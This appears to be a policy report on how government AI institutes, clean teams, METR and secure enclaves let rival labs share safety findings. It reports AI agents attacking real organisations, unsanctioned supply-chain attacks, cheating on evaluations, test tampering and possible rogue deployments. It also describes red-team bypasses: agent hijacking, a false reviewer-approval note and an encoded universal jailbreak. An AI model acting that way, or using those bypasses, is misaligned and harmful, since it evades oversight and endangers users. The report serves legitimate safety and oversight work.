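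No British rule requires companies to submit models before release. UK AISI's director said in March 2025 that they do so to learn of any dangers in their software (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). This private benefit makes an institute easier to start than a pool of findings. In the three-lab example, a lab that contributed to a sanitised pool while its rivals stayed out lost 1 and received nothing. If an institute's feedback is worth 2 to the lab (another invented number), the lab gains a net 1 even if no rival takes part, so it needn't guess what the others will do.

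Token contributions are also less of a problem, because the institute runs the tests itself. A lab can still weaken the tests by allowing too little time or access.

### What testers can see across companies

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes how it followed up. In September, it ran simulations with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October, it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack in the original incident. Although each company could have studied its own model, UK AISI could look for the same behaviour in both.

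In July 2026, the institute also reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A tester that keeps seeing cheating has reason to look for a cause that several labs share, or for a weakness in its tests, whereas a lab that catches its own model cheating may blame a single training run. That month the institute published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. Labs have good reasons to hide how these mitigations work, so an outsider that has attacked several of them is unusually well placed to compare them.

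Comparisons between companies need care, though, because a model's score depends partly on how hard the testers work to draw out its abilities, for example by improving the prompts, adding software tools or training the model further. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, acknowledges that limited time forces testers to choose how much of this work to do for each model, which affects how well results compare. A gap between two companies' scores may therefore reflect a difference in the testers' effort.

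### The agreements

CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to its announcement, the agreements gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release, and it planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

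The three newer agreements date from 5 May 2026. They cover tests before and after release and joint research on capabilities and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may also provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may be able to answer it without safeguards, so a tester who sees only refusals learns little about how dangerous the model could be.

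CAISI's channel includes xAI, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum. The announcements do not mention Amazon or Meta, which are members, so the two channels cover overlapping but different groups of companies.

UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. It added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft partnership covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI risks.

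The full terms on which companies submit models for testing do not appear to be public in Britain or the United States. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company may veto a publication, or whether an institute may warn one company about a flaw it found in another's model. In a February 2024 statement of its approach, UK AISI said it would publish selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. That leaves the institute, perhaps together with the company, to decide what counts as sensitive.

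### From testing to private feedback

Once a company has given access, testing proceeds in stages. UK AISI's 2024 account describes three tiers, which it called a work in progress:

- **Light** testing is automated and covers many areas quickly. The whole process, including quality checks and a report, takes one to two weeks.
- **Standard** testing follows if the light tests suggest a worrying increase in ability. Staff spend another one to two weeks devising new attacks and looking closely at individual successes and failures.
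- **Elevated** testing can take several weeks. Experts attack the model at length, and the institute may run trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who don't.

A company that plans to release a model in ten days will get the first tier at most. The institute can keep testing after release, but by then its feedback can only help fix a product already in use.

The institute shares its results privately with the developer. It may describe a specific attack so that the developer can block it, or report that the model complies with explicitly harmful requests in some area. The institute has also said that the science is not mature enough for its tests to certify a model as safe, so a developer can't treat a report that raises no concerns as proof of safety.

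### The safeguard tests of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of safeguard testing by the two institutes. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the testing is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers strengthen their systems. Both companies had given the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and safeguard details.

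According to OpenAI, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent through the content it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could take over the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models for biological weapons, and sent the company more than a dozen reports.

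Anthropic had the institutes attack its classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. The testers got past an early version by adding a false note that human reviewers had approved the material. They also built a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, by encoding the conversation so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to the universal jailbreak, because patching that one attack would have left similar ones open.

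The private feedback produced good results. The testers found flaws that the developers' own staff had missed or dismissed, and the companies made specific repairs. The companies wrote these accounts and chose what to include, but they had little reason to invent embarrassing flaws. The accounts are weaker evidence that the institutes act as a hub between rivals, because each company describes repairs to its own products, and other developers learned about the attacks because Anthropic and OpenAI decided to publish them.

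### How lessons reach other developers

An institute can pass a lesson from one company to another without revealing its source. Suppose its testers find that a false note of approval defeats company A's classifier. They can try the same trick on company B's and, if it works, report the flaw to B without mentioning A. Whether they may do this depends on A's agreement with the institute, but even a strict agreement would be hard to enforce because testers, like the employees who change jobs in Arrow's argument, take what they know with them. An institute that tests five companies in turn therefore probably spreads some knowledge of attacks among them, whether it plans to or not.

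Published tools are a more visible route. UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in May 2024. Two years later it released a collection of the methods and practices it had developed while testing frontier models, which it describes in *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. A lab that uses these tools and methods can run tests the same way the institute does without seeing any rival's results.

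Institutes can also turn lessons into general guidance. UK AISI did this on a small scale in February 2025 with its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which drew on its own safeguard testing to propose how anyone should evaluate protections against misuse. Its broader *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices and controls that UK AISI considers most urgent, based on three years of testing and research with industry and with CAISI. It argues that capabilities have outpaced several of the practices that companies use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute says it does not want to impose requirements. It hopes that developers will help to work out best practice, which could later inform formal standards.

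This kind of guidance protects confidential details by generalising from them. If three companies' monitors all miss the same kind of file transfer, the institute can advise every developer to log such transfers without revealing whose monitors failed. But readers can't check the evidence, so they have to trust that the institute has seen enough to justify the advice. The advice may also be too general to act on, especially for training failures, which are hard to describe without revealing confidential details. And because guidance takes months to write, it is a poor way to warn developers about a new jailbreak.

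UK AISI can be more specific when the mistake is its own and it has no other company's confidence to protect. After the August incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes to help others who do similar work.

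### Sharing with other governments

An institute may also brief its counterparts abroad. In 2024, several governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and undertook to share research, evaluation results and technical tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way to decide what is appropriate. If sharing would build trust, skills or consensus, the institute should consider two dangers. The information might include a company's sensitive or proprietary material, and it might advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. The answers sort information into three groups:

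| Group | Examples | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Detailed test methods, preliminary research, capability forecasts, results of pre-release tests once the model is out | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Keep out of the network, but perhaps share with a close ally |

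The proposal gives much weight to the risk of losing companies' trust. If a company's results are passed on more widely than it expected, it can share less next time. An institute that cannot compel disclosure, and may not know what to ask for, might not notice that the company has held something back.

The other main danger is leaks, which become more likely with each additional recipient. Thurnherr warns that leaked results could help malicious users and also point competitors toward lines of research they had not thought promising.

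She classes a test result as "high trust" before the company releases the model and as part of the "gray area" afterward, because it is then less commercially sensitive. But a warning is often most useful before release, while other labs can still change their plans. Rules that keep companies willing to submit models therefore also delay when other labs can learn from the results.

The network has since settled on less sensitive work. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare evaluation tools and discuss the difficulties of testing AI agents, and the network completed its first guide to best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International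 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Nearly all of this work falls into Thurnherr's first group.

More sensitive exchanges take place between pairs of governments. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. Later that year, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026, they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

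### How neutral the institutes are

An institute has no AI model to sell, but it answers to a government and depends on the companies it tests.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 12 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported, citing the Telegraph, that the administration had changed its mind. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and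 Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and concludes that UK AISI can no longer assume it will have privileged access. Even a short gap can cause the institute to miss a release, which matters because its value lies in comparing companies' newest models.

Legal powers might help. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the British approach. But a British law could put an American company under conflicting pressure from two governments, and the company might then keep its model out of Britain. Compulsion would also work better for models than for findings, because an institute can hardly demand a report of a failed training run it has never heard of. It needs companies to volunteer such findings, and they may be more guarded with a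 body that can use what they say against them.

CAISI's difficulties come from its own government. It has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more attention and money.

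Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an account in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would report to two White House officials, one of them the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. His office had made the request to withhold models from Britain. If that account is right, Cairncross helps to run CAISI and also has a say in what Britain's institute may see.

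CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and by August members of Congress were asking why. It can still give each company private feedback, but other developers lose the most open way to learn what it finds.

An institute's ties to national security agencies are harder to judge. UK AISI strengthened its test environment with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The two bodies also jointly issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Such partners know about real attackers and can help protect a company's secrets. But intelligence agencies also have uses for unpatched software flaws, so a developer, especially a foreign one, may wonder whether every flaw it reveals will be used for defence.

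The institutes also have close ties to the industry. UK AISI has recruited senior staff from DeepMind and published research with Anthropic on how attackers can poison training data. OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. These ties can be useful, since good testers often come from the labs and an underfunded institute tests badly, but they also give an institute reason to avoid offending a company whose next model it hopes to see. UK AISI's published findings about Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra were unflattering to both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that it will accept some friction with developers, though outsiders can't know what it has agreed to leave out.

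Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that UK AISI is well placed to be an "honest broker" in technical matters because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. They also want it to help British firms that test and certify AI systems win business at home and abroad. These two roles could conflict, because an institute that promotes its own country's testing companies would have a stake in which outsiders the developers choose to trust.

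## Clean teams and independent reviewers with access to several developers

Rival companies that want to compare secrets without involving a government can use a clean team, an arrangement borrowed from corporate mergers. Before two competitors merge, they need to know how much the deal would save, which may mean comparing supplier contracts, costs and customer lists. But competition law requires them to keep competing until the deal closes, and if it falls through, neither wants the other to know its prices. The clean team is a separate group that may see both companies' confidential data but may release only reviewed results.

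### How a clean team works

Most clean team members are consultants, accountants or lawyers from outside firms. A company can add its own people if they have no part in pricing, sales or product planning, and companies sometimes choose recently retired managers for this reason. Members are not allowed to discuss what they see with commercial staff. The data is kept in a separate online store that records who opens each file and can block copying.

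Suppose the companies want to know how much they would save by buying steel together. The team compares the two sets of contracts and drafts a report. A competition lawyer checks that the draft doesn't reveal either company's prices, and the executives receive a single estimate of the saving. Team members usually promise to stay out of pricing and sales jobs for a set period, often about a year, if the merger fails. Joint ventures between competitors use similar teams, sometimes for as long as the venture lasts, because the parent companies still compete with each other.

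Clean-room engineering has a similar name but a different purpose: reproducing what a product does without copying its code. One group studies the product and writes a description of its functions. A separate group, which has never seen the original, builds a new version from the description. Phoenix Technologies used this method in the 1980s to write its own version of the IBM PC's start-up software. The separation helps a company prove that it wrote its own code if a rival sues for copyright infringement.

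A clean team lets the same people see several rivals' secrets, whereas clean-room engineering keeps a rival's secrets away from the people building the product. A lab that receives a rival's mitigation might try clean-room engineering by having its safety staff describe the fix to engineers who had not read the rival's report. This would protect the lab less well than it protected Phoenix, because the secret in a training method is usually the idea itself, which the description would reveal to the engineers.

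### Three developers with the same failure

Suppose developers A, B and C each discover that a coding model has learned to alter the tests that grade its work. They suspect similar training setups caused this, but none wants to describe its setup to the others. They appoint a clean team of outside researchers and a competition lawyer.

Each developer deposits a description of how it calculated rewards, a dated log of changes to the training setup, and about a hundred transcripts of the model tampering. It also deposits the rate of tampering before and after each change, measured with a test that all three run in the same way. The developers withhold their model weights, full training data, computing budgets and release plans, which the team doesn't need. The team may compare the logs and rates but may not rank the three models or estimate how capable they are.

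The logs might contain the following (all the figures are invented):

| Developer | Changes just before the fault appeared | Tampering before | Tampering after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Let the model see the tests; used a second model as a grader | 0% | 9% |
| B | Let the model see the tests; rewarded speed | 0% | 6% |
| C | Let the model see the tests; set longer tasks | 0% | 7% |

None of developers A, B and C can tell from its own records which of its two changes caused the fault, but the team can see that only one change is common to all three. This is still weak evidence, because the developers might share something none of them logged, such as a flaw in public software. The team therefore asks each developer to repeat a short run on its own premises with the tests hidden, and to report only the new tampering rate. If tampering almost disappears at all three, the team has probably found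 the cause.

The clean team may then release two kinds of result. All three developers receive a joint finding, for example that hiding the tests cut tampering to below 1%, and each receives a private note about its own setup. The lawyer reviews both but may not recognise a training secret, so each developer also needs someone on the clean team who would, perhaps a safety researcher who agrees not to work on training for the next year.

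The joint finding will reveal something however carefully the team words it. Advice to hide the tests tells each developer that its rivals had been showing them. If the team adds that the fault was worst where a second model did the grading, B and C know that they didn't use one, so they learn that A did. With three members, any exact count of how many use a method gives somebody away:

- If the count is none or three, every developer knows what both rivals do.
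- If it is one, the developer that uses the method learns that neither rival does.
- If it is two, the developer that doesn't use it learns that both rivals do.

Competition law may also require a minimum number of contributors before a group publishes combined figures. The team could instead issue a list of checks for each developer to run, without counts, and include a few checks that weren't based on any developer's data. This would make it harder for rivals to infer what each developer does, though they would waste some effort on the extra checks.

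A clean team suits training failures better than ordinary sanitising because the team can study the full details before anyone removes them. In this example, the useful lesson is simple once found, but a sanitised report from A alone would not have contained it. A clean team would help much less if the lesson itself were a valuable method.

### METR as a standing clean team

Negotiating a new clean team for every failure would be slow. An evaluator that works with several developers already has confidentiality agreements and technical staff, and could do the same job whenever needed. The most obvious candidate is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies what AI models can do and the risks they pose. It has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

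METR's internal rules resemble those of a clean team. In a February post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. Under the policy, staff should not even deny that METR has access to a model, because an outsider could use such denials to work out which models it does have.

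These walls protect the companies, but they also make it less likely that anybody will connect related cases, such as when one researcher sees A's model tampering with its tests and another sees B's model doing the same. Connecting them requires somebody with access to information from several developers, which METR had in early 2026.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the same terms. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then published a joint report, over which the companies had no right of approval. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue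 deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one that was hard to stop.

The pilot shows that four rivals will share confidential material with the same outsider at the same time and on the same question. The terms were generous to them, though. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, at any point before approving its material for the report. They could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR disclosed this only where it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, but the three developers with the tampering models would need such comparisons, at least within the confidential exchange. METR mentions no separate channel for passing lessons between participants in its summary of the process, so they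 presumably learned about one another mainly from the public report.

METR has also gained comparable knowledge of two companies' defences. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and in October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A weakness common to both systems would be ideal for a clean team to pass on.

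### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR's most in-depth examination of a single developer was at Anthropic. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined internal data on model performance, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

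METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The lower figure might mean that Anthropic had understated its earlier results, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A reviewer with internal data from several companies would be better able to tell which explanation is right.

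METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors' work. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

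Rival developers therefore learned the conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. They can look for a similar acceleration in their own data, but they may not know which signs METR found most telling or what Anthropic had changed. The redactions may well have been justified, since a recipe for faster AI development could be dangerous. They may also have protected the commercial lead of a company about to go public, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered. These were terms for informing the public while keeping the evidence from rivals, so a clean team that compared training failures would have to negotiate different ones.

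Private access still improved what the public learned. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Readers of the public version alone could not have known that the estimate was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

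### Levels of access and security

A clean team has to decide how much it needs to see. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on this question, including people from frontier labs. The resulting paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), uses three levels of access. The last column below applies them to the model that tampers with its tests.

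| Level | What the evaluator receives | What a clean team could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers and basic documentation | Measure how often the model tampers |
| AL2, grey-box | Partial access to internals, raw reasoning, more detail on training and safety measures | Compare training changes and read what the model was reasoning when it tampered |
| AL3, white-box | Weights, architecture, training data and full development records | Trace the fault to particular training examples |

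Hurel and colleagues also apply the levels separately to different kinds of access, such as model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. A clean team could therefore see detailed training records without having access to the weights. A developer worried mainly about model theft might accept this more readily than a general promise of "deep access".

The RUSI paper lists seven security risks, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. It recommends controls based on familiar security principles: giving each person as little access as the job requires, collecting as little data as possible, and setting an end date. In the three-developer task, the team would receive a hundred transcripts instead of the whole archive, and its logins would expire when it reports.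 The paper assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. Google, one of the companies that would grant access, helped to pay for the work, although the paper's authors state that its views are their own.

In August, the evaluator METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, and it treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator that holds secrets from five developers is a more attractive target than one that serves a single company. Secure enclaves could replace some of the trust placed in an evaluator's people and systems with trust in hardware.

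### Who pays, and who depends on whom

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access and free use of their models. It is funded by donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, takes the opposite view of fees, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as in larger and better-established industries.

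How much it matters who pays the reviewer depends on the job. Companies that hire a clean team for a merger want the right answer, because they will lose money on a wrong one. The three developers would likewise want to know what had gone wrong, so splitting the fee among them would not do much harm. Payment matters more when the reviewer gives a public verdict on a company's risks, because the company may prefer a comforting answer to a correct one.

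An evaluator funded by donations still depends on companies for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR can only do this kind of work if companies let it in. It admits that the need for good working relationships affected its four-company pilot, including the option to leave silently and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

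There is some evidence that reviewers can criticize a developer without losing access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, but Anthropic gave METR much greater access a few months later. That is one company's reaction, during a period when it was publicly promising more outside scrutiny, and another developer might respond to criticism by choosing a gentler reviewer.

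### Memory and later jobs

When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it already had some of the non-public evidence behind the report from other collaborations. This probably improved the review, but it also shows how knowledge carries over between projects. A researcher who knows why developer A's training run failed will ask sharper questions at developer B, whose staff may infer the lesson from those questions. METR tells employees to base their comments about labs on public information. Such a rule can prevent careless remarks, but it can't keep confidential knowledge from influencing what a researcher chooses to examine.

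A merger team deals with this partly by restricting its members' later jobs. That works because members usually stay with the same employer, which can assign them other work for a year. An evaluator's employee can resign and join a lab, and California, where METR and several of the labs are based, generally refuses to enforce noncompete agreements. Confidentiality agreements still bind former employees but are hard to enforce. METR's account of its safeguards describes background checks, training and restricted access, but no limit on where staff may work next. A notice period during which departing staff see no new confidential material would be a modest improvement.

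### The developer's veto

Companies have given METR different terms at different times. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redacted material, which included some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. Redactions that don't affect the conclusions matter little to a reader. An unused veto still has some influence, because reviewers know about it while they write.

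Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside verdicts cannot replace public evidence. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator has to make a judgement, whereas a financial auditor can check a company's figures against an accepted standard. Others can't improve on that judgement or learn from it unless they can see the evidence behind it. The argument is strong for risk assessments, where the method itself is in dispute, but weaker for the test-tampering case, because a developer advised to hide its tests can try it and see whether it works.

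A veto would do the most damage in a joint project. If each of the three developers could block the report, the one with the most to hide would decide what the other two learned. The developers could instead agree in advance that each may remove its own secrets, but may not change the conclusion or hide that it removed something. METR's November terms were close to this. If A then withheld something important, B and C would at least know that it had, and could decide how much of their own material to deposit next time.

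## Secure enclaves: testing a model when neither side reveals its secrets

A developer that lets METR or a government institute examine its model has to trust people to keep its secrets. The evaluator has secrets too, chiefly its test questions. If it tests a model through the developer's ordinary online service, the developer receives all the questions and may train a later model on them, even by accident, which would spoil the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models they tested.

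The evaluator could keep its questions private by running the model on its own computers. But the company would then have to hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and anyone who stole them could run the model without paying to develop it. Until recently, companies and evaluators relied on contracts and promises not to keep records of the questions.

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. The company sends in its model, the evaluator sends in its questions, and the enclave releases only the results they have agreed to share. In this double-blind evaluation, the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the company can't see the questions.

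### How an enclave protects data

The operator of an ordinary cloud computer can in theory read everything on it. The operator can also run a different program from the one a customer requested and return false results. An enclave makes both much harder by using secrets that the chipmaker builds into the processor.

Intel and AMD burn secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements without revealing it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. An outsider can therefore tell a real enclave from a program imitating one, as long as nobody has extracted the private key.

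When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A cloud employee who copied the memory would get unreadable data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it saves to disk. Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support this kind of protection.

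Encryption keeps the operator from reading the data, but it doesn't stop the software inside the enclave from misusing it. The software could be written to send the evaluator's questions to the company, or an administrator with remote access could change it to do so. The enclave therefore runs a stripped-down operating system that doesn't support remote login, a keyboard or a screen, and the parties check every layer of software before they send anything.

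Checking begins with measurement. As each layer loads, the layer below it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the software. A common method combines these fingerprints into a single value, *m*. If *H* is the function that calculates a hash, each new layer updates the value to

*m*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*m*<sub>old</sub>, *H*(layer)).

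The final value depends on every layer and the order in which they loaded, so altering any layer changes the value. An attacker has no practical way to build a harmful layer that produces the correct value.

The chip then signs a report of these measurements, called the attestation. Whoever asks for the report supplies a random number that the report must contain, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Only that enclave can read data encrypted with this key.

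An evaluator can't learn what the software does from its fingerprint alone, so the parties also need reproducible builds. The programmers publish the source code and a way of compiling it that produces the same file every time. The evaluator, or somebody it trusts, can then read the code, build the file and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the attestation. One honest person who repeats the build can expose an operator that has substituted other software.

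Each party makes these checks for itself and releases its data only if everything matches. The chipmaker's firmware is closed, so the parties have to trust it. But every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard for a cloud company to alter it for one victim. Trask and colleagues argue that, if everything else is in order, the cloud company and the chipmaker would have to collude to read the data or fake the results.

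### The seven steps of a double-blind evaluation

PySyft is open-source software through which a developer and an evaluator can manage a double-blind test. It comes from OpenMined, a non-profit that works on ways to use confidential data without handing it over. A test with PySyft has seven steps:

1. The two sides agree to run a test. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its questions and the code that asks and scores them.
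2. One side starts an enclave, usually on a cloud service, and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its material, with the right format but invented contents. The other side uses it to write and try out its code.
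5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, and may redact passages of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's redacted code, along with proof that the hidden passages use only approved operations, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side, or both, they chose in advance.

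Redaction is the hardest part to get right, because each side wants to read all the code that will handle its secrets, but a company's code may reveal how its model is built. Most of that code consists of basic operations from public libraries like PyTorch, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, and the trade secret is how the company combines them.

The company can therefore hide a passage of code if it uses only operations on an allowlist, which excludes any that could send data over a network or save it where another program would send it out. Software checks the hidden passage against the list, and the evaluator receives an attested result. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't send out the test questions, but doesn't learn how the model works. An evaluator can hide its scoring methods in the same way.

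The results could still leak secrets. For example, an evaluator's hidden code might copy parts of the weights into a file of scores. Capping the size of the results limits this risk. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, so a one-megabyte file could hold at most a millionth of it.

### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined first tried the process in 2024 with staff from UK AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. The trial used only public material. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100.

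*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, about 4%. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

The pilot achieved its purpose of showing that two organisations could approve a computation together. But the researcher who proposed the test could see the model's whole architecture, which no developer would accept for an unreleased model. Participants found the technical detail overwhelming and asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. The team also warned that when many GPUs work together, the timing of their messages might reveal something about the model.

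If the test involved real secrets, the half hour on a call would be a small part of the work. By 2026, the method's developers had concluded that legal agreements and code review delayed double-blind tests more than slow computing did.

### The Gemini pilots of 2026

Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations with real secrets on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Two evaluators tested the proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google calls it "frontier class", although it is a small, fast model from 2025 and far weaker than the company's best.

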